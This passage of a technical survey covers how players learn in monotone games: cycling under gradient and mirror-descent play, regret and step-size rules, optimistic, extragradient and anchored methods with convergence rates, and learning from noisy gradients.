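This behaviour hurts the players even though their regret is low. Dynamic regret compares a player's total loss with the loss from the best action in each separate round. Here, the amounts by which the two players could have reduced their losses add up to $|x_1| + |x_2|$ in every round. This sum is at least their distance from the equilibrium, so their combined dynamic regret grows linearly. Cai and Zheng list linear dynamic regret as the general worst case for gradient descent in monotone games.

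Plain play does converge in cocoercive games, as the results on the forward-backward method showed, if the constant steps are short enough.

### Recurrence under every choice of mirror map

Changing the distance function does not stop the cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies dual averaging in continuous time in finite two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, such as matching pennies. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, holds even if the two players use different functions $h_i$.

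Their proof uses the Fenchel coupling again. Under $\dot y = -F(x)$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}C_h(x^*, y) = -F(x)\cdot(x - x^*).$$

In a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium $x^*$, the right-hand side is zero, so the coupling is constant and play stays on one of its level sets. The motion of the scores also preserves volume, because the loss from each of a player's options depends only on the opponent's play. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning near almost every starting point. The scores can be unbounded, since adding the same number to all of a player's scores doesn't change play, so the proof uses the differences between scores, which the constant coupling keeps bounded.

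In discrete time, play does not even stay on its level set. The coupling is convex in $y$ with gradient $Q(y) - x^*$, so it lies above its tangents. With exact gradients and a common step size,

$$C_h(x^*, y_{t+1}) \ge C_h(x^*, y_t) - \eta_t\,F(x_t)\cdot(x_t - x^*) = C_h(x^*, y_t).$$

Because the coupling never decreases, neither exponential weights nor the projected version can converge to $x^*$ unless play starts there, whatever the step sizes. The same inequality applies to harmonic games if each player's coupling is weighted so that the product is zero.

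Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the coupling falls until the players have abandoned every option that isn't part of any equilibrium. Play then cycles among the remaining options, and converges to a single profile only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and it is pure. Recurrence also holds in zero-sum polymatrix games with a fully mixed equilibrium, and after rescaling any player's payoffs.

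The players' regret stays low throughout. In continuous time, player $i$'s total regret never exceeds $\max h_i - \min h_i$, whatever the opponents do. For exponential weights in matching pennies, this bound is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however long play continues.

### Low regret and fast convergence from the same steps

A constant step $\eta$ gives fast convergence in a strongly monotone game but poor protection against arbitrary opponents, because the standard regret bound contains the term $\tfrac12\eta\,G_i^2\,T$, which is linear in $T$. Under noise, a constant step also keeps adding error. Steps proportional to $1/t$ address both problems.

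Let the observed gradients be unbiased with mean square at most $G^2$, and let $a_t$ be the expected squared distance to equilibrium in a $\mu$-strongly monotone game. With $\eta_t = 1/(\mu(t+1))$, expanding the square as before gives

$$a_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{2}{t+1}\Big)a_t + \frac{G^2}{\mu^2(t+1)^2}.$$

Strong monotonicity also implies $\mu\|x - x^*\| \le \|F(x)\| \le G$, so $a_1 \le G^2/\mu^2$. By induction, $a_T \le G^2/(\mu^2T)$. Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2024), in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, state the bound with an extra factor of 4 and credit it to earlier work. The bound does not require $F$ to be Lipschitz, a condition that they say fails in many games of interest.

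The same kind of step keeps each player's regret at order $\log T$ against any opponents, because strong monotonicity makes every cost strongly convex in the player's own action. No method can guarantee regret of lower order than $\log T$ for strongly convex costs, or converge faster than $1/T$ in general when gradients are noisy. Jordan and colleagues call a method that achieves both rates doubly optimal.

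When $F$ is Lipschitz and the gradients are exact, this protection slows convergence. In the ring with $c = 2$ and the same start, the firms are 0.06 from equilibrium after 100 rounds with steps of $1/(2(t+1))$, and less than a millionth away with the constant step $\tfrac18$.

### When nobody knows μ

Choosing the step $1/(\mu(t+1))$ requires knowing $\mu$, which depends on every player's costs. If players overestimate $\mu$ and use $\hat\mu$ instead, the squared distance to equilibrium may fall only like $T^{-2\mu/\hat\mu}$. At that rate, if $\hat\mu = 10\mu$, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

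Jordan and colleagues let chance choose the step. In every round, each player draws a whole number from a geometric distribution with mean $\log(T+10)$, independently of everyone else. If $M$ is the largest number that the player has drawn so far, the next step size is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+M}}{t+1}.$$

The numerator grows slowly, to about $\log T$ by the end, but it eventually exceeds the constant that the game requires, whatever $\mu$ is. From then on, the steps are long enough. The slow growth adds only logarithmic factors to the bounds. Expected regret is of order $\log^2 T$ when the player's cost functions are strongly convex, and if all players use the rule in a strongly monotone game, the expected squared distance to equilibrium is of order $\log^3T/T$. Players using this rule share no information, whereas earlier adaptive methods let them set their steps from everyone's gradients. Jordan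 and colleagues object that players who could coordinate that well would have no need to learn.

The rule has two limitations. Players must know the number of rounds $T$ in advance to set the distribution. The convergence bound also contains the factor $\exp\!\big(1/(4\mu^2\log(T+10))\big)$, which accounts for the rounds before the steps are long enough. For $T = 10{,}000$, this factor is about 15 when $\mu = 0.1$, but more than $10^{117}$ when $\mu = 0.01$. Multiplying all costs by a constant multiplies $\mu$ by the same constant, so the guarantee depends on the units in which players measure their costs.

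Their main application is a retailer that orders perishable stock at $c$ per unit, sells it at price $p$, and never observes unmet demand. The retailer cannot compute the cost of lost sales, but it can obtain an unbiased estimate of the slope of its expected cost. The estimate is $c$ if stock is left over and $c - p$ if everything sells. The expected cost is strongly convex if the demand density stays above some $\alpha > 0$ over the range of possible orders. The retailer doesn't know $\alpha$, so it cannot set the usual step sizes.

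### Games that change while the players learn

If the game itself varies at random from round to round around a fixed average, the variation acts like noise in the gradients. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (2024) proves for one class of network games that gradient play converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium of the game with the expected costs.

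*Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) considers games that change without a fixed average. In one case, the game settles down to a strictly monotone limit. Let $R_t$ be the largest difference between the gradient field in round $t$ and the limiting one. Each round adds an error of at most a constant times $\eta_tR_t$ to the usual inequality for the Bregman divergence. Mirror descent converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium of the limit if gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, the step sizes meet the usual conditions, and $\sum\eta_tR_t$ is finite. Steps of $1/t$ suffice if $R_t$ shrinks like $1/t^p$ for some $p>0$, and the players do not need to know $p$.

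If the game never settles, the players can at best follow its moving equilibrium $x_t^*$. With exact gradients, a constant step $\eta$ works well. If all the games share the constants $\mu$ and $L$, each round multiplies the players' distance from the current equilibrium by at most $q = \sqrt{1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2}$, then adds at most the distance the equilibrium moves. In the ring with $c = 2$ and $\eta = \tfrac18$, if changes in demand move the equilibrium by 0.01 a round, the firms' distance from it settles at no more than $0.01/(1 - 0.866) \approx 0.075$. The sum of squared distances over $T$ rounds is at most of order $1 + V(T)$, where $V(T) = \sum_{t\le T}\|x^*_{t+1} - x^*_t\|$ is the total distance the equilibrium travels.

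With noisy gradients, Duvocelle and colleagues find a trade-off for strongly monotone games. If $V(T)$ grows like $T^r$ with $r < 1$, steps proportional to $t^{-p}$ give an expected total squared distance of order

$$T^{1-p} + T^{2p+r}.$$

Shorter steps reduce the first term, which comes from noise, and increase the second, which comes from lagging behind. The two balance at $p = (1-r)/3$, which gives $T^{(2+r)/3}$. The average squared distance per round still tends to zero, but slowly, falling like $T^{-1/6}$ for $r = \tfrac12$.

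The best step sizes for a drifting game are therefore much larger than those for a game that converges to a limit. With steps of $1/t$ and gradients of norm at most $G$, online gradient descent can move play by at most about $G\ln T$ in $T$ rounds, so it must fall behind an equilibrium whose total back-and-forth movement grows at a rate of $T^r$.

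## Optimistic and anchored gradient methods

Plain gradient play spirals outwards in a purely rotating game because each player responds to the others' positions before the step, and those positions change during it. Two modifications correct this using only gradients. In optimistic methods, players step along an estimate of the gradient at the profile they are about to reach. In anchored methods, they add a shrinking pull towards their starting point.

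### Looking ahead

Suppose the players could step along the gradient field at the next profile:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta F(x_{t+1}).$$

This is an implicit step, since $x_{t+1}$ appears on both sides. Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium of a monotone game and ignore limits on actions. Writing $d_t = x_t - x^*$ and expanding the square of $d_t = d_{t+1} + \eta F(x_{t+1})$ gives

$$\|d_{t+1}\|^2 = \|d_t\|^2 - 2\eta\,F(x_{t+1})\cdot d_{t+1} - \eta^2\|F(x_{t+1})\|^2.$$

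Monotonicity makes the middle product non-negative, so the implicit step shrinks the distance at any step size. In a plain step the last term has a plus sign, which causes the outward drift. But the implicit step would require each player to know everyone's next action before choosing their own.

G. M. Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 approximates the implicit step with two explicit ones:

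$$y_t = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta F(x_t)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta F(y_t)\big).$$

The first line is a plain gradient step from $x_t$ to a trial profile $y_t$. The second steps again from $x_t$, using the gradient at $y_t$. Away from the boundary, $y_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ differ by $\eta\|F(x_t) - F(y_t)\|$, which is at most $\eta^2L\|F(x_t)\|$ when $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz. So for small steps, $F(y_t)$ is close to $F(x_{t+1})$, the gradient that the implicit step requires.

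L. D. Popov's method of 1980, now usually called the optimistic gradient method, saves one of the two gradients by reusing an old one:

$$y_t = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta F(y_{t-1})\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta F(y_t)\big).$$

The players play $y_t$ and keep $x_t$ as a private base point. The first line treats the last gradient they saw as a forecast of the next, and the second moves the base using the gradient that arrived. Without limits on actions, the base point can be eliminated, which leaves one rule for the profiles actually played:

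$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 2\eta F(y_t) + \eta F(y_{t-1}).$$

The step uses $F(y_t)$ plus the change since the previous round, as if the gradient were about to change by the same amount again.

Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, sets out Popov's original convergence proof, which later authors often overlooked. Its main inequality is

$$\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \le \|x_t-x^*\|^2 - (1-2\eta L)\|x_{t+1}-y_t\|^2 - (1-\eta L)\|y_t-x_t\|^2 + \eta L\|x_t-y_{t-1}\|^2.$$

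The last term arises because the forecast is imperfect. It has the same form as the second term one round earlier, so after summing over rounds each such square has the coefficient $-(1-3\eta L)$. If $\eta L < \tfrac13$, the sum of the squares is finite, so the movements tend to zero, and play converges to a single equilibrium. Popov treated two-player zero-sum games, but the argument extends to every monotone game with a Lipschitz $F$, though it doesn't give a convergence rate.

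### Three firms that only rotate

Take the ring of three firms with $c = 2$ and remove the terms that pull each firm towards its own best output. Firm $i$'s cost is then $2x_i(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1})$, and

$$F_i(x) = 2(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}).$$

Actions can be any real number. Every profile with three equal actions is an equilibrium. The entries of $F$ sum to zero, so play that starts at $(1, 0, -1)$ can settle only at $(0,0,0)$. When the actions sum to zero, $F(x)$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $\omega = 2\sqrt3 \approx 3.46$ times as long.

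Let $\eta = 0.1$. A plain gradient step leads to $(0.8, 0.4, -1.2)$, and each such step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2\omega^2} = \sqrt{1.12} \approx 1.06$. Extragradient uses this profile only as a trial point. The gradient field there is $(3.2, -4, 0.8)$, and applying it from the starting profile leads to $(0.68, 0.4, -1.08)$, which multiplies the distance by 0.946. The implicit step would multiply it by 0.945.

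For the optimistic method, treat the plane of profiles that sum to zero as the complex numbers, where applying $F$ means multiplying by $i\omega$. Trying $y_t = \lambda^t$ in the one-line rule gives

$$\lambda^2 = (1 - 2i\eta\omega)\lambda + i\eta\omega, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2\omega^2}\Big) - i\eta\omega.$$

The two solutions have sizes of about 0.93 and 0.37. The second solution's contribution dies out quickly, so the distance to equilibrium is soon multiplied by about 0.93 each round. The first round is still a plain step outwards, because there is no earlier gradient to compare with. After 50 rounds, the optimistic firms are 0.04 from equilibrium, compared with 24 for firms using plain steps.

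The step size of 0.1 is slightly above Popov's limit, which is 0.096 here. Staying below that limit is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and in this game the method converges for any step size below $\tfrac16$.

### Why extragradient suits repeated play badly

An extragradient step needs $F(y_t)$, the gradient at a trial profile used only to compute the step. When one person computes an equilibrium, this only doubles the work. But players in a repeated game see gradients only at profiles they play, so they would have to spend every other round at the trial profile. In the rotating game, 50 rounds would then give 25 extragradient steps and leave the firms 0.35 from equilibrium.

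The method also gives no protection against opponents who behave differently. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) gives an example. A player with cost $x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]$ starts at the base point 0, and the opponent alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1. The first gradient is 1, so the player tries $-\eta$. In that trial round the gradient is 0, so the player returns to 0. This cycle repeats, at a total cost of 0. Playing $-1$ throughout would have saved 1 in every other round, so regret is half the number of rounds.

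An optimistic player would do much better here. The rounds with gradient 1 push that player's base point down by $\eta$, and the rounds with gradient 0 leave it where it is. The base point therefore drifts to $-1$ and stays there, and regret stops growing. Against arbitrary opponents the method keeps regret at order $\sqrt T$, because each round's linearised regret satisfies

$$g_t\cdot(y_t - u) \le \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta_t} + \eta_t\|g_t - g_{t-1}\|^2.$$

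The player's regret grows only with errors in the forecast, but an adversary can make these errors large in every round. The $\sqrt T$ bound therefore requires step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, whereas the convergence results below use a constant step size.

### How fast the last iterate converges

With exact gradients, no limits on actions and a constant step, Golowich and colleagues proved for monotone games that

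$$\|F(y_T)\| \le \frac{60D}{\eta\sqrt T},$$

where $D$ bounds the starting distance from an equilibrium. Both $F$ and its Jacobian must be Lipschitz, and the step can be at most $1/(150L)$. It was already known that at least one of the first $T$ rounds has a gradient this small. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient cannot later grow by more than a constant factor. In 2022 Cai and colleagues removed the condition on the Jacobian and allowed any convex action sets, with the tangent residual in place of $\|F\|$. They proved the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate for extragradient.

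The optimistic firms converge geometrically in each rotating game, which is consistent with this rate because the geometric factor depends on the speed of rotation, and no single factor holds for all such games. When $\eta\omega$ is small, one round multiplies the squared distance by about $1 - \eta^2\omega^2$. For a fixed number of rounds $T$, in the game with $\omega = 1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, the squared distance falls only by a factor of about $e$ over the $T$ rounds. The firms are then still at about 0.61 of their starting distance, and $\|F\|$ is still about $0.61\,D/(\eta\sqrt T)$.

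Golowich and colleagues extend this lower bound to every method that computes the next profile as a fixed linear combination of the last few profiles and their gradients, including gradient descent with momentum. The bound does not cover the average of the optimistic method's profiles, whose gap falls at the rate $1/T$. To get that rate for the actions they actually take, players need a rule that changes over time.

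### Anchoring

In 1967 Benjamin Halpern studied maps $M$ that never increase the distance between two points. To find a fixed point, his method mixes each application of the map with the starting point:

$$x_{t+1} = \beta_t\, x_0 + (1-\beta_t)\,M(x_t).$$

With $\beta_t = 1/(t+2)$, the distance between $x_t$ and $M(x_t)$ is at most $2\|x_0 - x^*\|/(t+1)$. According to *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (2026), no deterministic method that accesses $M$ only by applying it can improve this bound, even by a constant factor.

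Linear maps show what the anchor does. If $M$ is linear, working out the first few terms gives

$$x_t = \frac{1}{t+1}\big(x_0 + Mx_0 + M^2x_0 + \dots + M^tx_0\big),$$

so the anchored profile is the average of the path that unanchored play would have followed. When $M$ is a rotation, that path circles forever while its average closes in on the centre. Anchoring makes the players play the average.

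For general monotone games there is a second explanation, which Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, set out. An anchored gradient step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_tF(x_t) + \beta_t(x_0 - x_t),$$

which is a plain step of size $\alpha_t$ on the field $F(x) + \frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t}(x - x_0)$. This field is strongly monotone with constant $\beta_t/\alpha_t$ even if $F$ is only monotone. A fixed anchor would leave play short of the equilibrium, so its weight has to fade, though not before it has damped the rotation.

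Halpern's method applies directly to the implicit step, which never increases the distance between two profiles in a monotone game. In 2021, TaeHo Yoon and Ernest Ryu replaced the implicit step with extragradient and proved that $\|F(x_T)\|$ is of order $1/T$ in games without constraints. They proved that no gradient-based method can guarantee a faster rate for all smooth monotone games. Anchored extragradient still needs gradients at trial profiles and can have linear regret.

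### The accelerated optimistic gradient algorithm

Cai and Zheng combined the anchor with optimism in 2023. In round $t$ each player plays $y_t$, observes the gradient $g_t$ and moves the base point $x_t$:

$$y_t = \Pi\Big(x_t - \eta_t g_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t+1}(x_1 - x_t)\Big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t - \eta_t g_t + \tfrac{1}{t+1}(x_1 - x_t)\Big).$$

Suppose all players use a constant step $\eta \le 1/(\sqrt6\,L)$ in a monotone game whose feasible profiles are at most $D$ apart. From the second round on,

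$$\mathrm{Gap}(y_T) \le \frac{55D^2}{\eta T}.$$

The proof uses a quantity of order $t^2$ times the squared residual. This quantity can rise, but it stays bounded, so the residual falls like $1/t$.

The result also bounds dynamic regret, which in symbols is

$$\mathrm{DR}_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T\Big(f_i(y_t) - \min_{u\in X_i} f_i(u, y_{-i,t})\Big).$$

Each round adds at most that round's gap to the dynamic regret. A gap of order $1/t$ therefore keeps dynamic regret at order $\log T$, and a gap of order $1/\sqrt t$, as in the optimistic method, keeps it at order $\sqrt T$. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret against an adversary. Cai and Zheng leave open whether $\log T$ is the best possible when all players are learning.

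The anchored method's faster rate is a worst-case guarantee, and in an easy game it can converge more slowly than the plain optimistic method. In the three-firm game with $\eta = 0.1$, the anchor keeps play roughly $4/t$ from equilibrium, or about 0.08 after 50 rounds. The distance under the optimistic method is half that and keeps shrinking geometrically. The anchored method is faster when rotation is slow. If $\eta\omega = 0.01$, it takes about 2,000 rounds to cut the distance tenfold, while the optimistic method takes about 46,000.

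Sohrabi and colleagues simplify the tuning of anchored optimistic methods and give bounds with much smaller constants. Without constraints, their bound on the gradient norm at the base point approaches $16.2\,L\|x_0-x^*\|/(t+6)$ at the largest step size they allow.

### Anchoring without optimism

Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proposed plain gradient descent with an anchor in 2019. Their analysis came arbitrarily close to a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the gradient norm without reaching it. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, closed the gap by choosing a number $\gamma\ge2$ and letting the anchor's pull fade faster than the step size:

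$$\beta_t = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+t} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_t = \frac1L\,(\gamma+t)^{-1/2}.$$

An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The schedule balances two effects. A plain step can stretch the squared distance from equilibrium by a factor of up to $1 + \alpha_t^2L^2 = 1 + 1/(t+\gamma)$, and the anchor's pull, $\gamma/(t+\gamma)$, is of the same order and larger. Play therefore stays within $\sqrt{12}$ times its starting distance from equilibrium. The proof next shows that successive profiles differ by at most order $1/t$. Rearranging the update gives

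$$F(x_t) = \frac{(x_t - x_{t+1}) + \beta_t(x_0 - x_t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The numerator is of order $1/t$ and the denominator of order $1/\sqrt t$, so $\|F(x_t)\|$ is of order $1/\sqrt t$.

Surina and colleagues study unconstrained two-player zero-sum games. Days later, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) added a projection to the update and extended the result to all monotone variational inequalities with a Lipschitz $F$. For $\gamma = 2$, its bound on the tangent residual is about $223\,L\|x_0-x^*\|/\sqrt{T+1}$. Anchoring alone therefore has the same worst-case rate as optimism alone, and combining the two gives $1/T$. In an easy game, however, anchoring alone is far slower, and the three rotating firms would still be about 0.03 from equilibrium after 10,000 rounds.

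This schedule has an advantage in repeated play, because the steps already shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. The projected update is online gradient descent on the altered gradients $g_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t}(x_0-x_t)$. The usual proof bounds the linearised regret on those by order $\sqrt T$, and the alteration adds at most

$$D^2\sum_{t\le T}\frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t} = \gamma LD^2\sum_{t\le T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{t+\gamma}},$$

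which is also of order $\sqrt T$. One set of step sizes therefore gives both convergence in monotone games and low regret against anybody.

| Method | Last iterate in smooth monotone games | Regret against any opponents | Dynamic regret if all players use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | May never converge | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Extragradient | $1/\sqrt T$ | $T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Optimistic gradient | $1/\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, with shrinking steps | $\sqrt T$ |
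| Anchored gradient descent | $1/\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Anchored extragradient | $1/T$ | $T$ | $\log T$ |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | $1/T$ | $\sqrt T$, with adaptive steps | $\log T$ |

### Optimism with entropy

Players who randomise over a finite list of options often prefer exponential weights to projection. The optimistic version, called optimistic multiplicative weights or Optimistic Hedge, updates the probability of option $k$ by

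$$x_{t+1,k} \propto x_{t,k}\,\exp\big(-\eta\,(2g_{t,k} - g_{t-1,k})\big).$$

Optimistic multiplicative weights has some of the best known regret bounds for finite games, but its last iterate can converge extremely slowly. In 2024 Yang Cai and colleagues showed that for every number of rounds $T$ there is a zero-sum game with two options per player in which the last iterate's duality gap is still above a fixed constant after $T$ rounds. The projected optimistic gradient method guarantees a last-iterate gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in all such games.

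*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the slowness to equilibria near the edge of the simplex. The analysis follows the players' scores, the running totals that exponential weights converts into probabilities. Each optimistic update reduces an energy function of the scores by an amount that depends on the function's curvature. For a player with two options and probability $p$ on the first, that curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. If the equilibrium is close to the boundary, play spends long stretches where the curvature is tiny and the energy hardly falls.

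They prove a matching upper and lower bound for zero-sum games with one fully mixed equilibrium. If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in that equilibrium, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium shrinks like

$$\exp\big(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T\big),$$

up to constants. The factor $e^{-1/\delta}$ is about 0.14 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.000045 for $\delta = 0.1$.

The best round so far has a better convergence guarantee than the latest one. In every game with two options per player, the smallest gap among the first $T$ rounds falls like $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No such guarantee holds for the distance between the players' probabilities and those of the equilibrium, because in some games all of the first $T$ profiles stay far from the equilibrium. The guarantee is also of limited use to players who cannot tell which round was best.

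Earlier proofs that the last iterate converges assumed a unique equilibrium or a starting point close to an equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) removed the uniqueness assumption for a class of zero-sum matrix games with a fully mixed equilibrium, and proved linear convergence after an initial period. Orabona then proved convergence from any fully mixed start, if $\eta L < \tfrac13$, for every smooth two-player zero-sum game in which each player's cost is convex in their own mixed strategy. Popov's proof does not transfer directly because the slope of the entropy is infinite where a probability is zero. Projected play slows down only near an equilibrium, but entropic play can also slow down because it is near the boundary. Orabona found the missing boundary argument with help from ChatGPT. The theorem gives no rate, and the 2024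 examples rule out any rate that holds for all games.

In two-player zero-sum matrix games, players can avoid this slowness by running optimistic multiplicative weights privately and playing the average of its outputs so far. Let $A$ be the loss matrix, $q_t$ the opponent's private output in round $t$, and $\bar q_t$ the average the opponent plays. The private algorithm needs the loss vector $Aq_t$, which the player can recover as $t\,A\bar q_t - (t-1)\,A\bar q_{t-1}$ because losses are linear in the opponent's strategy. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) shows that this method keeps each player's dynamic regret at order $\log T$.

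### When the others use a different method

All these convergence rates assume that every player runs the same method, usually with the same step size. This is a strong assumption for competitors who may not know one another's rules. In the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ and step size $\eta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 0.995 if both players are optimistic and by about 1.005 if both use plain gradient steps. If only one is optimistic, the factor is about 1.00005, so play still moves away from equilibrium, but much more slowly than with plain steps.

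Cai and Zheng's 2023 algorithm answers this objection with a fallback that limits regret but doesn't guarantee convergence. Each player adds up the squared changes in their own gradient, $\sum_s\|g_s - g_{s-1}\|^2$. If everyone uses the algorithm in a smooth monotone game, this sum never exceeds $4500\pi D^2L^2$, and the player keeps the constant step $1/(3L)$. If the sum passes that threshold, at least one of these conditions has failed, and the player switches to steps that shrink as the sum grows. Regret is then of order $\sqrt T$ whatever the others do. The players don't need to communicate, but they do need upper bounds on $L$ and $D$.

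The threshold is very conservative. In the rotating three-firm game with actions limited to $[-1,1]$, it is about 2 million. A firm's gradient changes by at most 8 between rounds, so the sum grows by at most 64 per round, and any opponent would need at least about 31,800 rounds to trigger the switch. Anchored gradient descent needs no switch but has the slower rate.

A player in a mixed population therefore keeps low regret. If the other players' linearised regret is also low, average play in a monotone game still approaches equilibrium.

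## Learning from noisy gradients or from payoffs alone

The convergence rates for optimistic and anchored play assume that every player sees the exact slope of their own cost. A seller who estimates that slope from one day's customers gets a noisy estimate, and a seller who sees only the day's profit doesn't observe the slope. Both kinds of player can still learn, but more slowly.

Take noisy gradients first. In each round the players observe $\hat g_t = F(x_t) + \xi_t$, where the error $\xi_t$ has mean zero given the history of play and mean square at most $\sigma^2$. In a $\mu$-strongly monotone game with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient field $F$, this adds one term to the inequality for the expected squared distance $a_t$ to equilibrium:

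$$a_{t+1} \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,a_t + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

With a constant step, the mean squared distance to equilibrium settles at or below $a = \eta\sigma^2/(2\mu - \eta L^2)$ instead of shrinking to zero. In the ring of three firms with $c = 2$, $\eta = \tfrac18$ and $\sigma = 1$, this bound is $\tfrac1{16}$, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.25. Shorter steps lower the bound but slow the approach to it, which is why the $1/t$ rate for noisy gradients needed shrinking steps.

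Games that are only monotone are harder. In the zero-sum game with costs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, plain gradient steps have no inward pull at all. Extragradient creates one, but a weak one. If the errors in its two gradients are independent, then away from the boundary

$$a_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)\,a_t + \eta^2(1+\eta^2)\sigma^2.$$

The pull and the noise both scale with $\eta^2$, so for short steps the bound settles near $\sigma^2$, and shortening the steps further doesn't lower it. When the noise has mean square exactly $\sigma^2$, the inequality is an equality, so play stays near that distance.

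### A restoring force that fades

Regularisation adds $\varepsilon x_i$ to each player's gradient, as if their cost included $\tfrac\varepsilon2\|x_i\|^2$. This pulls play towards the origin and makes the field strongly monotone, with a constant of at least $\varepsilon$. Anchoring also makes the field strongly monotone, but it pulls play towards the starting point instead.

The strength $\varepsilon$ of the force should balance the error from regularisation against the error from noise. If we ignore the boundary, the equilibrium $x^\varepsilon$ of the altered game satisfies $F(x^\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon x^\varepsilon$, so regularisation causes an error of order $\varepsilon$. Noise keeps the players at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2\varepsilon)}$ from $x^\varepsilon$, and they need about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds to get that close. If they know the number of rounds $T$ in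 advance, they can set $\eta = 1/(\varepsilon T)$, which makes the noise error of order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt T)$. Choosing $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$ then makes both errors of order $T^{-1/4}$.

In 2026, Shinji Ito and colleagues proved this rate for the gap, as did Taoli Zheng and colleagues. Their guarantee holds only at round $T$, whereas an any-time guarantee holds at every round $t$.

Without a known horizon, $\varepsilon_t$ has to keep falling, and the target $x^{\varepsilon_t}$ moves as it does. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour use a bound on this movement, a constant times $|\varepsilon_{t-1} - \varepsilon_t|/\varepsilon_t$ per round, which is of order $1/t$ when $\varepsilon_t$ is a power of $t$. The players close the distance at a relative speed of $\eta_t\varepsilon_t$, so they trail the target by about $1/(t\,\eta_t\varepsilon_t)$. That makes three errors to balance:

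$$\varepsilon_t, \qquad \sqrt{\eta_t/\varepsilon_t}, \qquad \frac{1}{t\,\eta_t\varepsilon_t}.$$

With $\eta_t = t^{-3/5}$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/5}$, all three are of order $t^{-1/5}$. Both 2026 papers reached this any-time rate by tracking the solution of an altered problem. Halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds at this rate, compared with 16 times as many at $T^{-1/4}$.

Kim and Alacaoglu showed in September 2026 that the loss comes from the comparison, not from the missing horizon. Their method is anchored gradient descent with one noisy gradient per round:

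$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big((1-\beta_t)x_t + \beta_t x_0 - \eta_t\hat g_t\big), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{2}{t+2}, \quad \eta_t = \frac{1}{L(t+2)^{3/4}}.$$

The proof compares play with a noiseless twin $\bar x_t$ that starts at the same profile and uses the same steps. Monotonicity gives

$$\mathbb E\|x_{t+1}-\bar x_{t+1}\|^2 \le \big((1-\beta_t)^2 + \eta_t^2L^2\big)\,\mathbb E\|x_t - \bar x_t\|^2 + \eta_t^2\sigma^2.$$

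The anchor's pull is of order $1/t$ and the noise is of order $t^{-3/2}$, so the distance between the two paths is of order $t^{-1/4}$. The twin moves by order $1/t$ each round, and dividing this movement by the step size gives a residual of order $t^{-1/4}$, by the same argument as for anchoring with exact gradients.

Kim and Alacaoglu extend the twin's guarantee to actual play using the natural residual, because the tangent residual can jump at the boundary. The natural residual changes by at most a constant times the distance between two profiles. They prove an any-time rate of $t^{-1/4}$ for this residual, and also for the gap when the action sets are compact. Sohrabi and colleagues had already introduced the twin argument and proved this rate for games without constraints. Kim and Alacaoglu's result also allows the noise variance to grow with the squared distance from the starting point.

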